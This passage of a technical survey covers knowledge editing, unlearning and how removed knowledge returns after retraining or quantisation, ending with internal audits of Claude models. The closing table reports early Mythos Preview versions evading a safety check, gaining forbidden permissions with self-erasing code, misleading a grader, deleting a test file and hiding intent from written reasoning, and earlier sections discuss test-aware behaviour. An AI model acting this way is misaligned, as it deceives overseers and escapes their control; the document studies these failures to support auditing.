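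A two-dimensional example shows the side effect. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key retrieves itself, and let the edit make the key (1, 0) retrieve (0, 1). The difference v* − Wk* is (−1, 1), so the edit adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, but it also maps (0.6, 0.8), a key the edit was not meant to affect, to (0, 1.4). That key's dot product with the edited key is 0.6, so its output shifts by 0.6 times (−1, 1).

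A more realistic C reduces this damage. Suppose that ordinary keys lie along (0.6, 0.8) so often that C is ten times larger in that direction than at right angles to it. The same formula gives about (0.51, 0.89) for that key, much closer to the original. However, the key (0, 1), which the first edit did not affect, now gives about (0.64, 0.36). ROME protects common keys partly by changing the results for rare ones more, and a safety auditor may care most about rare inputs.

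The edit also leaves a trace in the weights, because every row of the added matrix points in the same direction. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this property may help identify the edited layer, which would be useful to an auditor who suspects someone has altered a model.

### What early editors damaged

To measure side effects, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. Each comes with paraphrases, to check that the edit holds when the statement is reworded. It also comes with questions about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should stay the same. For example, a model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris should still say that other Seattle landmarks are in Seattle.

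The table shows results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the share of cases in which the model preferred the new, false answer, and the last gives the share of neighbouring questions on which it preferred the true one. Knowledge Editor and MEND train a second network to predict the change in weights.

| Editor | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
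| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge Editor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME lowered the model's score on neighbouring subjects by only 2.7 percentage points. The version of MEND trained on CounterFact did slightly better than ROME on paraphrases, but the model it edited also gave the new answer for almost every neighbouring subject. This version of MEND would rank above ROME on the first two columns alone.

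The choice of control questions also affects how much damage an edit appears to do. The older zsRE benchmark uses facts unrelated to the edit as controls. The model's accuracy on these was 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after every kind of edit. Fine-tuning therefore looked almost harmless on zsRE, although it nearly halved the score on neighbours in CounterFact.

An edit can damage the text a model generates. Meng and colleagues edited the model to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After editing with MEND, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical researcher. After editing with Knowledge Editor, it sometimes only repeated the word "medicine". ROME avoided both problems in this example. But when fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models, they tended to find ROME's less fluent than those from fine-tuning with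 a limit, although more consistent with the inserted fact. The automatic scores had not shown this loss of fluency.

Even a clean edit may be too narrow. An edit to the sentence "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", because the model stores the two directions of the fact separately. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, also cites work in which editing a fact often failed to update other facts that follow from it. A safety edit could similarly stop a model from giving dangerous instructions under one description but not under another.

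### Constraining the change

ROME tries to keep disturbance to other keys small, but does not forbid it. Small disturbances can add up when a developer makes many edits to the same model. AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, adds a strict constraint. It collects a set of keys K₀ from text that represents the knowledge to be preserved, and allows only changes Δ to the weights for which

ΔK₀ = 0.

AlphaEdit projects its change to the weights onto the null space of a sample of keys, meaning the directions in which those keys have no component, so every key in the sample retrieves the same value as before. In practice, the keys may have a very small component in the directions used.

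In the two-dimensional example, protecting (0.6, 0.8) leaves the edit only one direction, (0.8, −0.6). The edited matrix then has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The key (1, 0) still gives (0, 1), and the protected key gives exactly (0.6, 0.8). But the key (0, 1), which was not in the sample, now gives (0.75, 0.25). If the sample had included it too, the protected keys would have spanned the whole space and no edit would have been possible. A real MLP layer has thousands of dimensions, so it has much more room for edits, but the constraint still doesn't guarantee that outputs stay the same for keys the sample missed.

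CrispEdit, from 2026, constrains the model's performance instead of the keys in a layer. It uses a loss that measures the model's general capabilities, estimates how sharply that loss curves as the weights change, and confines the edit to directions in which the curvature is low. Near a minimum, a small change δ to the weights raises the loss by about

½ δᵀHδ,

where the matrix H describes the curvature. In a direction with a curvature of 100, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the same step raises it by only 0.00005. CrispEdit can therefore make changes that AlphaEdit would rule out, provided that they do little harm to the capabilities it measures.

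Both constraints depend on the sample of data the developer chooses. If the sample contains encyclopaedia articles and ordinary questions but no dangerous requests, an edit could weaken the model's refusals without violating either constraint. To preserve refusals, the developer would have to include examples of them and then test the edited model on requests outside the sample.

### Whether location predicts success

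Meng and colleagues found that ROME generalised best in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also shown the largest effects on average. They took this as evidence that tracing had found where the model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this held for individual facts, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it recalled correctly. Editing methods such as ROME usually change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 16 to 20.

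For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect as

(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised),

where each p is the probability of the true answer in one of the three runs. If noise cuts that probability from 0.923 to 0.001 and restoring a layer raises it to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5. (They restored five neighbouring layers at a time, centred on the one in question.) They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

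Edits to layer 6 were no more successful with facts that tracing places there, which is evidence against the idea that editing works best where a fact is stored. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

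ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% may reflect poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of success, including paraphrases and neighbours, and with three other editing methods. They also tried different kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result for erasure is especially relevant to safety because a developer might expect to need a fact's location to remove it.

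The relationship was strongest for an edit that copied the design of causal tracing by training the model to give the right answer when the subject was noisy. Even for this edit, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact, and that an edit to one of them can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact equally well, but the edits to GPT-J also worked far outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model during a run, but they treat where a change to the weights would work best as a separate question.

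Some users of ROME skip the tracing step. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, used ROME on the layer that a software library sets by default. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that skipping tracing does little to reduce edit success. But it also means that an auditor can learn almost nothing from a successful edit about where the model had stored the judgement.

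Hase and colleagues studied only two models, both small by current standards, and used only short factual statements as prompts. A refusal mechanism that runs through several attention heads may not behave like a fact retrieved by an MLP layer.

### Edits that use another pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda offer another explanation for why ROME works in the wrong layers. They criticize the use of methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in a model's activations until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. Such a direction can combine a part that differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but normally stays constant (see the opening section).

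Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with activations

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x),

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit does the work. Nothing reads the first unit, and the second is always zero. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along an equal mixture of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The second patch works just as well, but it uses a pathway that the network never uses by itself.

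They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must name Mary as the person John gave something to. Earlier work had found that the MLP layer they chose contributed little to this task. The first column below shows how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared on average. The second shows how often the model switched to the wrong name.

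| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers cannot read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

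Removing the part that later layers cannot read eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. MLP layers have plenty of room for such combinations. This one has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

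They also showed that, in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the MLP activations. When they removed the unreadable part of that direction, the intervention's success rate fell below 0.1%. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues observed.

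Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers behind DAS, dispute this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They argue that even a correct explanation would fail the test in the table. In the small network, they remove the unreadable part of the third unit's direction and calculate that patching along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5.

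That calculation assumes the remaining vector stays shorter than length 1. If the researcher restores it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, the patch gives 5 and the third unit passes the test. They expected this rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but here it removes the discrepancy. The misleading mixture also passes, because the network's output depends on only one direction. The test cannot separate good explanations from bad ones in a network this small, which is a weakness of the example more than of the results for GPT-2.

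Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They think the search failed if the direction it found switches only 4.2% of answers, since DAS often reaches much higher figures when it finds something. They add that the preference measure can overstate an effect, because a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half the preference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a few components with a 50% effect each could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues' own experiments gave figures similar to Makelov and colleagues' for both locations, about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream.

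Their last objection is that the directions for factual recall came from training on a single pair of facts, so they may not work for others. This is a good reason not to treat such a direction as an explanation of how the model recalls facts. The objection is less reassuring about editing, because ROME is also meant to change one fact at a time and can succeed by the same kind of shortcut.

The checks matter more to an auditor than the argument over the word. If patching along a trained direction changes the output but patching the whole component does not, the direction is poor evidence that the component normally controls that output. An edit based on that direction might still work on the tested prompts while leaving the model's usual mechanism in place.

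### When other components compensate

An edit that removes a mechanism can also fail because other parts of the model compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and by how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer, replacing its activations with those from other prompts.

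They expected ablation to show the larger effect, because it removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. But for most prompts and layers, it showed the smaller effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. The model had not learned to compensate this way from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because its developers had not used dropout.

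Suppose a component contributes 3 units to the score for an answer. When an auditor ablates it, a later attention head adds 1.2 units more than usual and an MLP layer subtracts 0.8 units less. Together they restore 2 units, so the measured loss is 1, and the component appears only a third as important as it normally is. If the auditor repeats the ablation while holding all later components at their original activations, the loss is 3, which is the component's full contribution.

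A developer planning an edit needs both measurements. Measuring with later components held fixed correctly identifies a contributor to the behaviour, but only ordinary ablation predicts the effect of removing it. As with the refusal score in the opening section, self-repair can keep the score for an unwanted behaviour above zero, so the behaviour continues after the edit. The developer might also have to edit the backup, which may activate further backups.

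More recent evidence suggests that layers offset one another even when nobody has intervened. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, using cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In five of the seven open model families tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers typically had a similarity between −0.3 and −0.15, so each layer partly reversed the one before. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and appeared later in it. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution caused the next layer to adjust its correction to match.

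This could make edits behave differently in newer models. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the family that includes the main model used to develop ROME. In a model with the pattern, the next layer may cancel part of a change that looks large at the edited layer. ROME partly allows for this because it chooses the new value by its effect on the model's final answer, after all later layers have acted. But it measures that effect only on short prompts. Patrawala and colleagues found about one more correction per token for every additional 1,000 tokens of context, so a developer should also test an edit in long conversations.

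## Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Researchers usually test an edit soon after making it. A safety edit has to survive later changes, because developers often fine-tune and compress models before release, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. This matters most for dangerous knowledge, which developers try to remove from trained models through machine unlearning.

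### Hidden or removed

A model may stop answering a question because it no longer holds the answer, or because something keeps it from giving the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact only if

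I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, someone who studied the unlearned weights could only guess which year the training texts had given. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

A model that has lost a fact can give the same answers as one that has learned to withhold it, so ordinary tests, which look only at answers, may not distinguish the two. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that methods that change a model's weights usually assume held-out questions are enough to reveal any remaining knowledge. Probes can also miss remaining knowledge. Deeb and Roger discuss RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations on dangerous topics. Probes find little of the targeted knowledge in models treated with RMU, but people have still extracted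 it with jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions.

Further training is a better test, because a model that still has the knowledge but doesn't show it may need only a small change to use it again, while a model that has lost the knowledge must relearn it. In Jain and colleagues' counting experiments, models with a hidden ability recovered it faster than a model that had never had the ability could learn it. Deeb and Roger warn that relearning speed means little without such a comparison, and developers rarely have a copy of a large model that never saw the material. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow down fine-tuning, so a model could relearn slowly even if it never lost the knowledge.

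Their own test measures whether retraining a model on some of the removed facts brings back the others, not how many steps the retraining takes. Suppose a developer removes the dates of 785 unrelated events. The tester retrains the model on 628 of them and asks about the other 157. The date of one event doesn't help predict the date of another, so if the model now gets the 157 right, the dates must still have been in its weights.

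Deeb and Roger mainly tested three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing each unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning left the model's other abilities largely intact.

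The 88% recovery rate needs adjusting because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of 61.6%, so the unlearned model has regained about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing. Even with this adjustment, most of the knowledge had only been hidden.

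The results also suggest that facts taught in a separate round of fine-tuning are easier to remove permanently than facts from pretraining. A method that works on invented facts may therefore do worse on the knowledge developers most want to remove.

### Where a pruned concept returned

In an early study, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tracked how a removed concept came back in three small models that they had trained to label names in text. They ranked the neurons by the difference in their responses to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

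In DistilBERT (66 million parameters), this cut the F1 score, a measure of labelling accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score had recovered to 0.915. The concept had partly moved to earlier layers. The last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread more evenly across the layers.

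Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something related before. One had been most active on words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining, it was most active on "Palestinian" and "Maltese", though some of the earlier words later returned to being among its strongest activators. An auditor who monitored only the pruned neurons would have missed these changes.

The study is weaker evidence that the concept survived the pruning. The retraining data labelled place names, so the model could have learned them again, and it had needed only three passes over the data to learn the task originally. In DistilGPT2, pruning the concept neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, but pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking apparently did not find the neurons that model depended on most.

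### Editing the lookup instead of the output

If knowledge returns because an edit only stopped the model from outputting it, an edit closer to where the model looks it up should last longer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* on facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Their account of factual recall, which resembles Meng and colleagues', is that certain MLP layers look up the sport, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer.

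Causal tracing and similar methods rank components by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues expected this ranking to favour the components that extract the answer over those that look up the fact. To find the lookup components, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components until the model gave a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and let the main methods change the same number of weights.

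Next they retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, as much as 63% of the forgotten information came back, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where these models gave the new answer over 40% more often than models edited in any other location.

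The location of the edit matters because a model can use the same stored information in several ways. If an edit changes only the extraction, the residual stream still contains "basketball", and the model may still retrieve it when asked a different kind of question or after a little retraining. If the edit changes the lookup, "basketball" never enters the stream. In support of this explanation, probes still recovered the true sport from some early layers almost every time after edits guided by causal tracing. The relearning result is stronger evidence, because the probe result is not fully independent: Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers.

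Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing barely predicts where an edit will succeed. Guo and colleagues agree, and report that edits guided by such methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But Hase and colleagues measured the model's answer right after the edit, which a developer can change by editing any of many layers. Guo and colleagues located facts differently and also tested whether the change survived retraining. An edit's location may therefore matter little for whether it works at first but much more for whether it lasts.

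That conclusion depends heavily on one task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, retraining on half of the players naturally restored the rest. With more varied facts, no edit came undone, regardless of where in the model they had made it. It is also unclear what the 20% means. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so if 20% is the model's raw accuracy, the model was probably still giving many of the false answers it had been taught. In that case the false answers lastingly replaced the true ones, which is different from the model having no information.

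### Editing features out of the weights

Developers more often want to remove a whole subject than a list of facts. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced a method for this called PISCES. It uses the fact that an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

Σ aᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the vector that neuron i writes and aᵢ is how active the neuron is. The vectors are part of the weights, so changing them changes the model permanently. PISCES has three stages:

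1. *Find the features.* An SAE trained on the layer's outputs supplies a list of features. For each one, the method works out which tokens it makes more or less likely, and keeps it if those tokens mostly concern the target, such as Harry Potter. A person then checks the selection.
2. *Choose the vectors.* The SAE splits every vᵢ into features. The method selects a vector if a target feature f is at least τ times as strong in it as in the vector where f is strongest. Editing every vector would add too many small reconstruction errors.
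3. *Rewrite them.* In each selected vector, the method sets the target feature to −μm, where m is the feature's highest value in any vector and μ controls the strength of the edit. The decoder then rebuilds the vector, which replaces the old one.

The new value is negative, so an edited neuron counteracts the concept instead of just omitting it. PISCES may therefore work partly by building suppression of the concept into the weights.

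The researchers erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then retrained the edited models on text about the erased concept, after removing the answers to the test questions from that text. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's score. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits many facts at once, and ELM trains a small set of added weights.

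| Model and method | Concept, after erasure | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Concept, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 56.9% | 52.1% |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% | 100.8% |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 103.1% |
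| Llama, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |

On Llama, RMU and PISCES have almost identical results before retraining but differ by 28 percentage points after it (last column). Without the retraining test, a developer would have had no reason to prefer either. On Gemma, MEMIT did about as well as PISCES after retraining, but this may be only because MEMIT had destroyed so much general knowledge that the model had become bad at learning.

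Even with PISCES, half to two-thirds of the original performance came back. Some of this recovery may be real learning, because facts about one subject are related, unlike the dates of unrelated events. An article on golf may help a model answer a golf question that the article doesn't directly address. To distinguish such learning from hidden knowledge, the researchers would have needed a model that had never read about golf.

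PISCES also depends on how well the SAE has captured the concept. It worked best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and less well on uranium, which is closer to what a safety team would want to remove. Gur-Arieh and colleagues edited only MLP layers, although attention heads may store knowledge too. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later compared PISCES and RMU on eight of the concepts and again found them close on open-ended questions before any retraining. PISCES had concept accuracies of 6.5 on Gemma and 5.3 on Llama, compared with 8.2 and 4.8 for RMU.

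### Models that never learned

Developers can avoid having to remove knowledge by keeping it out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using either the full data or a filtered version. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8–9% of the total. A milder filter passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

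The researchers measured the unwanted knowledge with a public set of harmless but related multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so a model without the knowledge can appear to have it. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together.

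O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to exclude, and the models resisted relearning it throughout. They report that a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining. They concede that 10,000 steps is still not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run many more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power.

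Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well, so a search tool could supply what the training data left out. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations, reduced this problem and worked well alongside filtering. But all the defences failed when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied passages.

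Filtering may also be less useful against bad tendencies. Other teams removed toxic text from pretraining and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as willingness to help with a harmful request. If so, filtering would not have prevented Model B from refusing only when a request looked like a test.

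The models are small, have had no chat training and contain less knowledge than the best open models of their size, so the result may not hold for larger ones. They are still useful to auditors because O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered versions. An auditor could unlearn the filtered-out biology in the unfiltered model, then compare how fast it relearns that material with how fast the filtered model learns it. This would supply the baseline that most relearning tests lack.

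### Ordinary changes that can undo an edit

Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it, as Jain and colleagues had warned. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the filtered biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change.

Developers also compress models by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few levels, often 16. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, calculate that the smallest gap between levels in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is about 0.00084, while typical unlearning changes each weight by about 0.000001. Most weights therefore round to the same level as before. A few are close enough to a boundary that the change moves them to the next level, so rounding doesn't erase the edit completely.

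How much knowledge returns is less certain. Sadhu and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy on the forgotten questions rises by up to 5 percentage points after quantisation, but in their introduction they put the rise at 6 to 7 points. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that quantisation can restore 80% or more of the forgotten knowledge. This is a proportion, not a rise in percentage points, so it is hard to compare with the other figures.

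As a remedy, Sadhu and colleagues make fewer but larger changes. Their method, MANSU, uses EAP-IG to choose ten MLP layers, avoids the weights that matter most for other knowledge, and enlarges any remaining change that is smaller than the gap between quantisation levels. On questions about hazardous biology, quantisation then lowered the model's accuracy by a further 4 points instead of raising it. Their claim that the changes are guaranteed to survive quantisation seems too strong, because the levels are unevenly spaced and the method uses the smallest gap. A weight in a wider gap could move that far and still round to its old level.

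They also propose a measure of whether an edit has dismantled a circuit or only blocked its output. It compares the EAP-IG score s of each edge e in the circuit before and after unlearning:

CAD = Σ|s_e(θ) − s_e(θ′)| / Σ|s_e(θ)|.

A value of 0 means that the scores haven't changed, and Sadhu and colleagues take a value near 1 to mean that the circuit has been dismantled. MANSU scored 1.143, but editing a random set of components, equal in size, scored 0.743, so an edit can score fairly high without targeting the right circuit. EAP-IG scores also depend on gradients that pass through all the later layers. An edit that only blocks the output could change those gradients and raise the measure while leaving the stored knowledge intact. Retraining the model tests more directly whether the knowledge is gone.

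Other recent papers also report forgetting that survives quantisation. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that its method still kept memorisation of news articles and books low after 4-bit quantisation. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) observes that quantisation harms forgetting more than it harms general ability, and reports much better results when the weights most sensitive to quantisation are trained differently. Developers can apparently design unlearning to survive quantisation, as long as they test the quantised model. But forgetting that survives doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a change that only blocks the answer would also survive if it were large enough.

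The effect of merging models by averaging their weights is less clear. Merging an edited model in equal parts with its unedited original halves every change the edit made. If the edit suppressed knowledge, its effect might then fade and the knowledge return, as the planted medical bias faded when Wang, Bau and Wallace moved a model's weights back towards the original.

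## Internal audits of released frontier models

When a developer audits a model it plans to release, nobody has planted a fault for the auditors to find. Developers publish the results mainly in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has published the longest accounts of models' internals. In 2025 it ran the test that the opening section suggested for Model B on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It suppressed the model's representations of being tested and measured its behaviour again to see how much of the good behaviour depended on them.

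Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The model became modestly more likely to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, while other results changed little. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, offers two interpretations. The model may help with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious with a real attempt. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right. Anthropic could, for instance, look at misuse attempts by real users. If the representation of being tested is as active there as in the tests, the second interpretation becomes more likely.

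### Turning activations into text

The Opus 4.6 audit also used natural language autoencoders, a new tool related to activation oracles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the activation verbaliser, turns an activation v into a short text. The other turns the text back into an activation v̂, and training rewards the pair for making v̂ close to v. Unlike activation oracles, which learn from questions with known answers, this method needs no answers.

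This training doesn't reward texts for being true or even readable, but they still became more informative during training in all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents with baseline tools at investigating a model that had been deliberately made misaligned. But a text that only repeats the words around an activation should also help to rebuild it. This text inversion could explain some of the verbaliser's successes, as it can for activation oracles.

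### Searching the training of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview describes a much larger search. The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They listed concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, test awareness and distress. An automated pipeline then built contrasting pairs of texts for each concept, which the researchers used to find the matching features. They added features that had stood out when they read individual transcripts.

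They applied these features to transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant:

1. They sampled transcripts at intervals and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in each transcript.
2. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set.
3. A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
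4. They filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

A threshold like this flags, for each feature, about one ordinary transcript in 100, however well the model behaves. With 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. The number of flags therefore doesn't measure how often the model misbehaved, and the result depends heavily on the filtering.

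The search found at least one problem that developers could fix. A training task required Mythos Preview to delete some files, but because of a bug the model had no tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing so. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding an action the model represents as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere, as in emergent misalignment.

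Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the search revealed, but it never used the feature activations directly as a training signal. This avoids most of the risk that commenters raised about Hubinger's scheme, which is that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. Each correction still selects somewhat for models that set off fewer flags.

### What the written reasoning left out

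Models such as Mythos Preview write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct. The text is an incomplete record, and Anthropic disclosed an incident that could have influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their written reasoning. The table describes six episodes that Anthropic examined with the verbaliser, in some cases alongside the SAE. The white-box analyses used various early versions of Mythos Preview.

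| What the model did | What it wrote | SAE features | Verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched a running program's memory for credentials | Suggested tools for reading the memory | Security risks, unsafe code | Extracting secrets |
| Planned a way round a safety check that had blocked it | Agreed that the block was right | Policy violation, evasion, secrecy | A legitimate solution |
| Gained forbidden permissions with code that then erased itself | Called the plan "sneaky", but gave tidiness as the reason for the erasure | Strategic manipulation, concealment | Avoiding detection |
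| Submitted an answer it had seen by accident | Planned a margin of error that would not look implausibly tight | Cheating, avoiding suspicion | Hiding that it knew the answer |
| Used forbidden macros and added a variable stating that it had not | Nothing about a grader | – | Misleading a grader |
| Deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files | Argued that deleting is not modifying, with nothing about grading | Self-aware rule-breaking | Worry about a penalty |

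Internal evidence added least in the case of the leaked answer, since anyone who read the model's reasoning would have caught it. It still supports the view that the exposure was an accident, because no worrying feature was active when the model wrote the database query that exposed the answer. The last two episodes are better examples of internal evidence revealing something missing from the text, since the model's output never mentioned a grader.

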